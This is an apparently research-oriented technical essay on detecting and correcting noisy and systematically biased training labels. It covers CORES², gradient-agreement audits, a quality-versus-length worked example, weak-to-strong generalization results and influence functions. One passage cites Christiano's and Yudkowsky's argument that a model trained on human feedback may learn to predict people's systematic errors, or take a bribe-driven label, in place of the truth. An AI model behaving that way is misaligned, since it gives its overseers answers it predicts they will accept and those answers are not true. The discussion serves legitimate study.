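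According to Chen and colleagues, an optimal selection requires the correctly labeled examples of each class to have the same *support* (the set of inputs that can occur) as the whole class. Class-conditional noise meets this condition as long as some labels in each class are correct, but instance-dependent noise mostly does not.

The problem is easier to repair when annotators mislabel only some of the hard cats. If they mislabel 80%, deleting those examples leaves 20%, and giving each remaining hard cat five times the weight would restore the balance, but the developer would need to know the error rate. Correcting a wrong label is often better than deleting the example because it keeps the hard cat in the data.

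### A filter with a guarantee

*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a filter called CORES² that provably removes all instance-dependent errors under certain assumptions. It keeps an example if the loss on the given label is lower than the average loss over all possible labels or, equivalently, if the model gives that label a higher probability than the geometric mean of its probabilities for all the classes.

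With K classes, the geometric mean is at most 1/K, so the filter keeps every correct label to which the model gives a probability above 1/K, the probability of guessing it at random.

Removing the wrong labels is harder. If the model assigns an image of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", the geometric mean is 0.26, so the filter keeps the wrong label "dog". With probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the mean is 0.12, so the filter removes it. The filter needs confident predictions, so Cheng and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards confidence.

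They prove that the filter separates right from wrong labels perfectly if four conditions hold:

1. The correct label of each input is always its most probable true label, so there are no inputs whose true label varies.
2. For every input, annotators give the true label more often than any particular wrong one.
3. The weight of the confidence term lies in a certain range, which may be empty if the noise is extreme for some inputs.
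4. The model has unlimited capacity and enough training examples.

Cheng and colleagues connect their approach to the coherent gradients hypothesis. If the true label is the most common one for every kind of input, the gradients of similar examples should, on balance, reinforce the correct answer. But if annotators usually mislabel a certain kind of input, a model may learn their mistake as the rule.

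CORES² did well in experiments with artificial instance-dependent noise, even though no real network meets all the conditions. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ordinary training reached 44.6% test accuracy, compared with 74.1% under symmetric noise at the same rate. CORES² reached 79.7% on the instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, reached only 34.6%, which fits the argument that easily learned errors soon have low losses. CORES² brought a smaller gain on the real errors in Clothing1M, from 68.9% to 73.2%.

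### Two worlds with the same labels

Without such assumptions, noisy labels may not contain the answer. Im and Grigas (2023) prove this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* by constructing two situations that no method can tell apart.

There are three possible inputs, a, b and c. The true label is always positive for a and always negative for c, and annotators label both equally well in the two worlds. Only b differs:

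| Input b | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Annotators' errors | a quarter of the positives labeled negative | a quarter of the negatives labeled positive |
| Labeled positive | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The best prediction for b is "positive" in World 1 and "negative" in World 2, but annotators give b each label half the time in both worlds. More data from the same annotators would not help tell the worlds apart. Gradients would not help either, because an example's gradient depends only on the input, the given label and the model, which are all the same in both worlds.

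Let ρ be an upper limit, for any input, on the sum of the probabilities that a positive label is flipped to negative and that a negative label is flipped to positive. Im and Grigas show that for every method there is a case in which its expected error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at least ρ/16, however many noisy labels the method is given. In the example ρ is 0.5, so this minimum excess is about 3 percentage points. The result holds even if few inputs are close to the boundary between the classes and each class has some inputs whose true label is certain, two assumptions that make learning possible with class-conditional noise. Im and Grigas conclude that learning reliably requires either clean samples or strong assumptions.

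This is consistent with the positive results, because their assumptions exclude these two worlds. Menon and colleagues assume that annotators mislabel positives and negatives equally often at each input, while in each of the two worlds annotators mislabel only one kind. Cheng and colleagues' first condition rules out inputs like b, whose true label varies. If b always had the same true label and annotators got it wrong exactly half the time, the two worlds would again look the same, but that would violate the second condition.

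A lower bound of this kind concerns the worst case, so the errors in a particular dataset may still be correctable. But it implies that a method that appears to need no clean data must rely on an assumption about the errors. *MIND* (2026), for example, notes that error rates for individual inputs can't be recovered from noisy labels without further constraints, and it assumes that the errors come from a limited set of patterns.

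### The label-swap audit on different kinds of error

The audit, which tests whether an example's gradient looks more typical with a different label, also relies on an assumption. It compares each example with the average of its class, so that average has to reflect mostly correct labels or at least be distorted equally for all classes. Li and colleagues tested it on several kinds of error after the networks had memorized almost all the wrong labels. These are the results for ViT-S:

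| Labels | Source of errors | Wrong | Flagged | Wrong labels found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | random | 20.3% | 19.4% | 94% | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, similar class | random images, fixed wrong class | 20.1% | 17.9% | 86% | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10N "random-1" | one person per image | 16.5% | 11.8% | 69% | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10N "aggregate" | majority of three people | 8.3% | 4.5% | 51% | 0.958 |
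| CIFAR-10H | one person per image | 5.2% | 1.4% | 24% | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | random | 60.4% | 56.2% | 93% | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100, similar class | random images, fixed wrong class | 39.9% | 26.7% | 64% | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100N | one person per image | 41.3% | 19.2% | 45% | 0.912 |

Across the two networks tested, the number of labels the audit flagged was 78% to 98% of the number that were wrong under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For human labelling errors, the figure was 43% to 73% on CIFAR-10N and 33% to 46% on CIFAR-100N. The number of errors can't explain the difference, since the audit found 93% of the errors when 60% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong at random.

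The "aggregate" labels come from a majority vote among three people, which removes errors that only one person makes and leaves those that at least two share. The vote halves the error rate, but the audit finds a smaller share of the errors that remain. If a company has already cleaned its labels by voting, a gradient-based audit will probably perform worse than it would on the raw labels.

Human labellers often confuse similar classes. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into superclasses, such as trees, and 35% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N name another class from the same superclass. After 40 epochs, the audit of ViT-S found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. For ConvNeXt-T, the second network, it found 18% and 38%. Using all 50,000 images instead of 5,000 raised the share of same-superclass errors found to only 34% for ViT-S and 21% for ConvNeXt-T, so having too few examples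 per class was not the main problem.

Within CIFAR-10H, the audit found 39% of the wrong labels on photographs that people largely agreed about, but only 11% to 18% of those on disputed ones. Much of the signal disappeared during memorization. The audit's AUC on the same labels had been 0.97 after two epochs, and confident learning, which avoids memorization, reached 0.981.

Similarity between classes alone doesn't explain the low recall either. In another test, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain CIFAR-10 classes to one similar class, such as "truck" to "automobile" or "deer" to "horse". On CIFAR-100, they changed 40% of each class's labels to the next class in its superclass. The audit ranked these errors well, with AUCs of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100. It found 64% of the CIFAR-100 errors, compared with 28% of human errors within a superclass.

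There are two likely reasons. First, Li and colleagues chose which images to mislabel at random within each class, so the errors fell on easy and hard images alike. Most of the mislabelled trucks were ordinary trucks, whose gradients fit those of the other trucks well once the audit restored the label "truck". Second, most labels were still correct. Each CIFAR-100 class kept 300 of its 500 images and received 200 from a neighbouring class, so 60% of the images with any given label belonged there. The class averages therefore still reflected the true classes.

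Human errors concentrate on hard images, and in some classes they can outnumber the correct labels. Where that happens consistently, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports for a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, a model learns to treat the wrong label as correct. This explanation for the contrast is still an inference, because Li and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the mislabeled images on its own. Chen and colleagues' method of generating errors would allow such a test, by mislabeling the hardest 40% of each class instead of a random 40%.

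Some detectors do better on human errors than on synthetic ones. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.925 on the human labels of CIFAR-100N, but 0.691 when 40% of the labels in each class were changed to a neighbouring class. A network trained on the changed labels should give an unseen image from the class a probability of about 60% for the right label and 40% for the wrong one, so correct and incorrect labels are hard to tell apart. An audit designed for one kind of error can therefore look much better or worse than a rival, depending on which kind the test uses.

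The AUC for human errors stayed at 0.90 or above for ViT-S, even where the audit flagged few of them. Many of the errors it missed ranked high, just below the cut-off, so a reviewer who continued past the last flagged label would find more of them.

### Correct labels that look wrong

The opposite mistake is to flag a correct label because the example is rare or difficult. On clean CIFAR-100, the early audit wrongly flagged 9% of the images for ViT-S and 10% for ConvNeXt-T, mostly images the networks hadn't learned yet. For ViT-S, it flagged 65% of the images the network still misclassified and 3.6% of those it classified correctly. On Food-101N, whose labels come from web searches, 19% of the labels were wrong, but the early audit flagged 33% to 36%, and more than half of its flags were on correct labels.

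The audit raises far fewer false alarms by the end of training, but that is also when it misses the most human errors. The choice of checkpoint therefore trades false alarms against missed errors.

Selecting examples by their loss has the same problem. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that methods that train only on low-loss examples can wrongly exclude a group permanently, because a model that has rarely trained on the group never gets a chance to learn it. They propose including some rarely selected examples anyway and checking whether the loss on those examples falls.

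*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined co-teaching on images of skin conditions with 20% instance-dependent label noise. In the most common class, correct labels had clearly lower losses than wrong ones. In two of the rarer classes, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset, so a method that discards high-loss examples would discard these correctly labelled examples before most of the mislabelled ones.

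This happens partly because models tend to be underconfident about rare classes and overconfident about common ones. *CARE* (2026) argues that a single confidence threshold therefore rejects valid examples from rare classes while keeping wrong labels in common ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, prevents detectors from treating rare classes as mislabeled. In its introductory example, two classes each had five wrong labels, and the detector without calibration treated every example of the smaller class as suspect. Calibration helps when the classes differ in model confidence, but it adds no evidence about a rare example that resembles nothing else in the data.

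Deleting suspicious examples can harm minority groups. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied defences against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. The defences removed legitimate minority examples along with the planted ones, and in one case this lowered robustness on minority groups from 55% to 41%. Methods that give more weight to apparent minority examples also gave more weight to the planted ones, which raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97% in one test. *Like Oil and Water* also proves that, under some assumptions, one standard heuristic cannot distinguish minority examples from planted ones.

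Tracking examples over the course of training may separate mislabeled examples from correctly labeled minority examples better than a single score does. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives more weight to high-loss examples and still did better than its baselines when 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The paper attributes this to minority examples having consistently high losses, while the losses of mislabeled examples are erratic. But it tested only symmetric noise. If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake on a rare kind of input, there is no reason to expect erratic losses, and the mislabeled examples could look like a correctly labeled minority. For this reason, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harder test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels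 in minority groups and leaves all other labels unchanged.

Outside information can resolve some of these cases. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a separate set of examples with known group membership to weight each training example. Most correctly labeled minority examples received more weight than majority examples, while almost all mislabeled minority examples received a weight close to zero.

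## Systematic errors whose gradients agree with one another

Human errors on ambiguous photographs reinforce one another to some extent, because people tend to confuse the same classes. Errors from an annotator who nearly always picks the longer answer are a harder case, because they follow a rule that a model can learn from the input. Each error pushes the model in much the same direction, so they reinforce one another just as correct labels normally do.

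### The detection argument

Using gradient agreement to find wrong labels relies on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Correct labels follow patterns that many examples share, so their gradients agree with one another.
2. Wrong labels follow no shared pattern, so their gradients agree with few others.
3. A label whose gradient agrees with few others is therefore probably wrong.

The first premise is true of common kinds of examples but often false of rare ones, which leads a detector to raise false alarms. Chatterjee and Zielinski's hard ImageNet images, for example, had little mutual support even though most of their labels were presumably correct.

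The second premise is true of shuffled labels, because shuffling destroys any pattern, but it is false almost by definition for systematic errors, since a rule that a model can learn from the input is a shared pattern. The coherent gradients hypothesis explains why a model does well on new examples from the same source. A source with a length bias will label new examples with the same bias, so the hypothesis predicts that the model will learn the bias and does not support the premise.

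An agreement score compares each label with the rest of the data. If biased labels outnumber correct ones in the cases where the two differ, the correct labels disagree with the majority. The score can then miss the biased labels and flag the correct ones as errors.

### A worked example with quality and length

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company asks annotators to pick the better of two answers. The feature "quality" is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is, and "length" is +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. The label is +1 if the annotator picks the first answer and −1 otherwise. The correct label always equals quality.

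Quality and length conflict in a share c of the judgements. Annotators label a share b of these conflicts by length, which makes those labels wrong, and label the rest by quality. When quality and length agree, the label is always right.

A linear model predicts the label as a weighted sum of the two features. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error, so the negative gradient of each judgement is its label times its features. Averaging over the whole dataset gives a mean negative gradient of

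(1 − 2cb, 1 − 2c + 2cb)

In a large dataset, leaving out one judgement barely changes this mean. The agreement score of each judgement is its dot product with the mean:

| Judgement | Share of data | Negative gradient (quality, length) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 1 − c | (1, 1) | 2 − 2c |
| Conflict, right label | c(1 − b) | (1, −1) | 2c(1 − 2b) |
| Conflict, wrong label | cb | (−1, 1) | 2c(2b − 1) |

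Suppose 250 of 1,000 judgements are conflict cases (c = 0.25). The table compares annotators who rarely follow length with annotators who usually do. The last two rows give the model's weights after full training with and without a simple detector that removes every label with a negative score.

| | b = 0.2 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 50 | 200 |
| Score of wrong labels | −0.3 | +0.3 |
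| Score of right labels in conflict cases | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score of all other labels | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Trained weights (quality, length), all labels | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Trained weights after removal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

When b is 0.2, the detector removes exactly the 50 wrong labels, and the retrained model judges by quality alone. When b is 0.8, the detector removes the 50 correct labels that went against length and keeps all 200 errors. The model gave quality some weight before this cleaning but gives it none afterwards.

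The signs switch at b = ½ for any value of c. If only 2% of judgements are conflict cases, where the bias and the truth differ, and annotators label 80% of those by length, then 98.4% of all labels are correct, but the detector still removes the correct side of the conflict cases. A low overall error rate does not prevent this, because the result depends on which labels are in the majority among the conflict cases. In MultiPref, annotators chose a much longer answer about 73% of the time, but that figure is not an estimate of b, because the longer answer may have been better in many of those pairs.

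The usual checks can miss the problem. With b = 0.8, each wrong label ranks as more suspect than the 750 labels where the features agree, but less suspect than the 50 correct labels in conflict cases. The AUC is 750/800, or about 0.94, which looks excellent. Careful manual review of the 250 most suspect labels would find every error. But the 50 most suspect labels are all correct, so an automatic filter that deleted the most suspect 5% would delete only correct labels.

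Testing the model on new judgements from the same annotators also overstates its accuracy. The model trained with b = 0.8 picks the longer answer in every conflict case, so it matches 95% of the annotators' new judgements but is right in only 75% of cases. A model that judged purely by quality would be right every time but match only 80% of the judgements. Reidsma and Carletta found the same kind of inflated score when they simulated a coder who overused one label.

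Using losses instead of gradients does not help. In conflict cases, at the end of training with b = 0.8, the loss is 0.08 on each wrong label and 1.28 on each correct label. A filter that discards high-loss examples would therefore favor the wrong labels, as the agreement score does.

Gradients still contain some useful information in this example. As long as b is between 0 and 1, the conflict cases form two groups whose gradients point in opposite directions, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Someone who found these groups would know that the annotators had used two rules, but not which rule was right. If every annotator follows length in every conflict case, there is only one group, every score is positive, and the disagreement disappears.

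### Two labellers with the same labels

A more general argument does not depend on linear models or on any particular score. Suppose one company runs a help desk whose users want accurate answers, but its annotators always pick the longer answer. Another company sells a drafting tool whose users want as much text as possible so that they can cut it down. Its annotators also pick the longer answer, which is the correct choice for those users.

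Suppose both companies happen to collect the same questions, answers and labels, and train the same starting model with the same settings. An example's gradient depends only on the model's current parameters, the input and the label. These are identical at the first step, so the gradients are identical and both models move to the same new parameters. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two companies end up with the same checkpoints, losses, gradients and curvature.

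Any detector that uses only these quantities, including m-coherence, TracIn and the label-swap audit, must flag the same labels at both companies. Yet every label that favours a longer but worse answer is an error at the help desk and correct at the drafting company.

Randomizing the detector's decision does not help either. If it flags such a label with probability p, it misses the error at the help desk with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm at the drafting company with probability p. Its average error rate over the two companies is therefore ½ for any p.

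Im and Grigas's two worlds also had identical labels, but their example involved an input whose true label varied. Here every label follows a fixed rule, and the argument covers all of training. Unlike their theorem, this argument gives no minimum error rate for a particular kind of dataset. It also doesn't imply that both stories are equally likely. Someone who has watched annotators skim long answers has good reason to suspect the help desk's labels, but the gradients don't contain that evidence.

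A preference for simple explanations favours the truth when the correct rule is simple and the errors are messy exceptions to it. With length bias, this preference favours the error, because "the longer answer is better" is much simpler than any account of what makes an answer good.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar argument about human feedback in general. He argues that the best predictive explanation of human answers "is one that predicts the systematic errors in our responses", as quoted in a comment on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Zack M. Davis's 2024 dialogue about AI risk on the forum LessWrong. A model that fits the answers perfectly has therefore also learned the errors.

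The same discussion describes two video-labelling systems that Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, contrasted in 2015. One predicts what label a person would give, while the other works out what the video shows, roughly as a person's brain does. They give the same labels on ordinary videos, so ordinary training labels cannot distinguish them. They can differ on a video of a written offer to pay $100 for the label "apple", which the first system might label "apple" if it expects people to take the money. If the training set included such videos, labels from people who had taken the money would favour the system that predicts people's labels.

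### What a pretrained model adds

The argument about the two companies assumes that both start from the same model. This assumption is harmless for a network with random initial parameters. But chatbot developers start from a model trained on a huge amount of text, and that model may already represent the truth.

Suppose annotators mark the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. A pretrained model was trained on many texts that name Canberra as the capital, so it gives the label a low probability, and the label produces a large gradient at the first step. If Sydney really were the capital, those texts would have been different, and so would the starting model. The gradients therefore depend on evidence from the pretraining texts, which the annotators did not supply.

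The quality-and-length example shows where this evidence appears. Keep c at 0.25 and b at 0.8, but let the model start with a weight of 0.5 on quality and 0 on length, as if pretraining had taught it something about quality. The first gradients are now:

| Judgement | Negative gradient | Gradient length | Agreement score | Dot product with starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
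| Conflict, right label | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | −0.275 | 0.25 |
| Conflict, wrong label | (−1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 0.825 | −0.75 |

The agreement score does even worse than before because the wrong labels now have the highest scores. The model gives these labels low probability, so their gradients are longer and contribute more to the mean. But the length of the gradient identifies every wrong label, and so does its dot product with the starting weights, which is closely related to the score that Hölzl and colleagues use. The outside knowledge appears in how each label relates to the starting model, not in how the labels agree with one another.

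A developer could find the errors in this example without computing gradients, because the loss before fine-tuning is 1.125 on each wrong label and 0.125 on every other label.

If pretraining had instead given the model a weight of 0.5 on length and 0 on quality, the 50 correct labels in conflict cases would have had the long gradients. The reply therefore assumes that the model represents the truth and that its output on the task depends on this knowledge rather than on a prediction of what people usually say. It also assumes that the model is right where the annotators are wrong. People wrote most of the pretraining text, so a model may share their misconceptions, and it may have learned that people tend to rate long answers highly. To check whether a given starting model favors the correct labels, the developer needs some labels that they already trust.

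### Testing the reply with weak supervisors

The 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues are the best-known test of whether pretrained knowledge can overcome flawed labels. The models they used are now several generations old, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages. Burns and colleagues give much the same reason for optimism as the reply above. A strong pretrained model should already have good representations of the tasks that matter, so its supervisor only has to elicit what it knows.

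Their procedure has three steps. They fine-tune a small model on true labels and use its predictions on other examples as weak labels. They then fine-tune a large model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

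If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with open models, points out that a student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would recover none of it. Because the test uses new examples, recovering little of the gap can be a sign that the student has learned its supervisor's errors as a general rule rather than memorized individual labels.

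The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the best simple remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding confident predictions raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | training a chain of intermediate models helped, especially for large students |
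| Preferences between chatbot answers | roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% | further training on the conversations, without the ratings, added about 10–20% |

The chatbot company's task has the worst results. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may not naturally represent which of two answers people should prefer, at least not as clearly as it represents the topics of the language datasets. If they are right, the reply's main assumption is weakest for the labels companies use to train chatbots.

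The remedy for the language datasets adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. In a handful of settings, the student then matched the true labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on. The term helped little or did harm when the student and supervisor were similar in size, and on some datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. It strengthens the student's existing predictions whether or not they are correct, so it would also strengthen a length bias.

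Another experiment suggests that a student's internal representations can improve even when its supervisor's labels are flawed. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activations, using true labels. Its accuracy was 72% with the original pretrained model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for ordinary fine-tuning on true labels. Weak supervision had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, although training the classifier to recover them still required true labels.

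The students may also have succeeded on the language datasets because their pretraining text probably contained similar questions and answers. Burns and colleagues tested this with images, using labels from AlexNet, an old network, to train a classifier built on DINO, a model pretrained on images without labels. The student recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so familiarity with labelled versions of the task can't explain the whole effect.

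### How often students copy errors

A student that was always right would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on 60% of examples. Burns and colleagues found that students trained with ordinary fine-tuning consistently had high agreement with their supervisors, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students shared many of their supervisors' errors.

Some of this developed during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. Finding that moment requires true labels, and stopping according to the weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

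Larger students, however, agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors of other, smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth disagreed about what these results imply for Yudkowsky's argument. Turner cited the finding that larger students perform better even with the same weak supervisor. In Turner's view, larger models were not increasingly learning their supervisor's predictable errors, so the argument did not describe an obviously fatal problem.

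Wentworth replied with a rough estimate from the paper's graphs for the language tasks. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. Where it was right, the student agreed with it in about 90% of cases. Where it was wrong, the student agreed in about 70%, a middle value from a range that depended strongly on the student's size. The student's errors therefore broke down as follows:

| | Supervisor right (60%) | Supervisor wrong (40%) |
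|---|---|---|
| Student right | 54% | 12% |
| Student wrong | 6% | 28% |

The student was wrong in 34% of cases, and in 28% of all cases it gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor. Wentworth concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

A third participant, nostalgebraist, objected that this counts every shared error as a copied one. Two models can make the same mistake because a question is hard or because they have similar weaknesses, even if both train on true labels. A student about the same size as its supervisor makes very similar predictions, but it would probably do no better with true labels, so weak supervision explains almost none of its errors.

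This objection is sound, and the task design strengthens it. Burns and colleagues converted all the language datasets to questions with two possible answers, so a student that is wrong where its supervisor is wrong has to give the same answer. A student that guessed at random would match half of the supervisor's errors without copying any. Isolating the effect of the weak labels requires comparing the student with the same model trained on true labels, as the gap recovered does. If that model were wrong in 20% of cases, for example, the weak labels would account for a net 14 of the 34 points, which would be a large effect but half of Wentworth's figure.

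Wentworth's numbers also give a rough idea of how well a student could detect errors. Suppose a reviewer flags every label where the student disagrees with the supervisor. The supervisor is wrong and flagged on 12% of all examples, and right but flagged on 6%. Pretrained knowledge would make the flags useful, with a precision of 12/18, or about 67%, compared with 40% for labels picked at random, but recall would be only 30%. The experiments were not designed to test detection, and a score computed early in fine-tuning might do better.

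The two researchers also disagreed about a separate experiment with noisy image labels. According to Davis's dialogue, a network in that experiment could perform well on handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Turner noted that networks also coped with a fairly regular kind of error, in which the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. Wentworth answered that the correct label was still the most common one in those cases. When a wrong label became equally common, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%.

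In terms of the quality-and-length example, b is at most ½ in all of these experiments. They show that a network can ignore a regular error made by a minority of labels, but they do not test a bias that determines most of the labels for some kind of input. Turner found a weakness in Wentworth's explanation that the network simply learns the most common label for each image. Accuracy declined before the two labels were equally common, whereas under that explanation it should have stayed almost flat until then. The noise therefore had some other effect as well, perhaps because it left the network with too little clean signal to learn from.

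### When the student can learn the errors

Turner's evidence about larger students concerns the errors that small language models happen to make. These errors may be hard to predict, and the results change when the errors are easy to predict. *The weak-to-strong generalization (WTSG) paper in 60 seconds*, a summary on the same forum, describes a test in which Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence that stated the weak label as an opinion and asked the student for its own. The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt, and the benefit of the strong model's knowledge shrank substantially. When they instead replaced the weak model's mistakes with noise the student could not predict, the student performed better.

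Theoretical work points to the same condition. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) summarizes earlier results in which a student outperforms its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. In one line of work on predicting numerical values, the student's gain grows with the mismatch between the two models, and a student that could fit every mistake would gain nothing.

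Oh and colleagues analyse how this happens during gradient descent in a simple artificial setting. Each input has two patches that contain signals about the true label and one that contains noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn the easy signals but misclassifies half of the examples that have only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can classify every example correctly.

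The crucial examples contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor can label them correctly from the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from those labels. On examples with only hard signals, the supervisor's labels are right and wrong equally often, so it is plausible that their effects on what the student learns about those signals largely cancel out. The examples with both signals all push the student towards the truth, so the setting has the structure that the detection argument needs.

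With plenty of data, Oh and colleagues prove that the student can reach almost zero error on new examples while it still contradicts some of the weak labels it trained on. At that stage, its disagreements with the supervisor would reliably identify the wrong labels. But in their experiments, training until the student fitted every label raised its error rate on new examples to nearly the supervisor's. With less data, the student can fit all the weak labels and still generalize almost perfectly if the number of examples is above a certain threshold, but below that threshold, fitting them does harm.

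These results support checking for disagreement early in fine-tuning, as with scattered errors. They do not extend to a supervisor that is consistently wrong about the hard signals. If it always gave the wrong label when only hard signals were present, those examples would push the student towards an incorrect rule. The outcome would then depend on their number and strength relative to the examples that taught the correct rule.

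Removing suspect labels can also do harm when the student does recognize them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, a 2025 paper on language models, reports that strong models substantially overfit their weak supervisors' wrong labels. It warns that filtering alone can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones, the same gap in coverage that Chen and colleagues described for photographs. The paper therefore proposes improving the questions as well as the labels.

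Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Their student models had not trained specifically to imitate small models, but a model trained on human text gets a lot of practice predicting what people will say. Human errors may therefore be easier for it to copy than a small model's errors. A preference for longer answers should be among the easiest to copy, because a model can learn it from little more than word count.

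## Comparing labels with trusted examples

If biased labels outnumber correct ones wherever the two differ, comparing the labels only with one another favours the bias. A *trusted reference set*, a small set of examples whose labels the developer believes to be correct, adds evidence from outside the training labels. The developer can use it to check whether learning from a given training label would help or hurt the model on the trusted examples.

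### Scores against trusted judgements

In the quality-and-length example, annotators label a share b of the conflict cases by length instead of quality. Suppose an expert judges a few conflict cases, always by quality. With both weights at zero, each of these trusted judgements has the negative gradient (1, −1), so the mean is also (1, −1). A training label's score is the dot product of its negative gradient with that mean. In the last column of the table, the trusted set is instead a random sample of correctly labelled judgements, a share c of which are conflict cases.

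| Judgement | Negative gradient | Score, trusted conflict cases | Score, random trusted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 − 2c |
| Conflict, right label | (1, −1) | +2 | +2c |
| Conflict, wrong label | (−1, 1) | −2 | −2c |

The share b does not affect any of these scores. Wrong labels score −2 whether annotators follow length in 20%, 80% or all of the conflict cases. But if they always follow length, deleting the flagged labels leaves only judgements in which quality and length agree, and a model cannot learn from those whether quality or length matters. Reversing the flagged labels works better, because a comparison has only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong label makes it correct.

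Scores from a random trusted sample have the right signs, but the scores for conflict cases get smaller as c does. If only 2% of judgements are conflict cases, they score ±0.04. A random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no conflict case, in which case right and wrong labels on conflict cases all score 0.

Whoever labels the reference set must not share the annotators' bias. If the same annotators label the trusted conflict cases and follow length in 80% of them, the mean becomes (−0.6, 0.6). Wrong labels then score +1.2 and right ones −1.2.

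### The influence formula

The dot product describes one small training step. An *influence function* estimates something closer to what the developer wants to know, which is how the fully trained model would change if one label counted slightly more:

influence of label i = −g_refᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training label i. It gives the direction in which extra weight on that label would push the parameters.
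- H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the other examples resist a push. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into the distance that the parameters would move.
- g_ref is the gradient of the average loss on the reference set. Multiplying by it converts the movement into a change in that loss. The symbol ᵀ only indicates that the multiplication produces a single number.
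- The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient.

A positive result means that extra weight on the label would raise the loss on the trusted examples, so the label is suspect.

In the quality-and-length example with 1,000 judgements, c = 0.25 and b = 0.8, the trained weights are 0.2 for quality and 0.8 for length. A wrong label in a conflict case has the gradient (0.4, −0.4), and the trusted conflict cases have the gradient (−1.6, 1.6). H⁻¹ doubles vectors in this direction, so the influence is 2.56. Removing one such label should therefore lower the trusted loss by 2.56/1,000, or 0.00256. Retraining without that label lowers the loss by 0.00257.

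The curvature term, H⁻¹, doubles the estimate. If only 2% of judgements were conflict cases, H⁻¹ would multiply the vector by 25 instead of 2, because few other judgements would constrain the balance between quality and length.

Computing H exactly is infeasible for large models. A model with 42 million trainable parameters has a Hessian with about 1.8 quadrillion entries, which would take up about 7,000 terabytes. H may also have no inverse, since the loss of a neural network is often flat in some directions. Researchers therefore approximate H and usually add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible, a step called *damping*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used such approximations in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image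 models with 300 million parameters.

### Finding biased comparisons in a reward model

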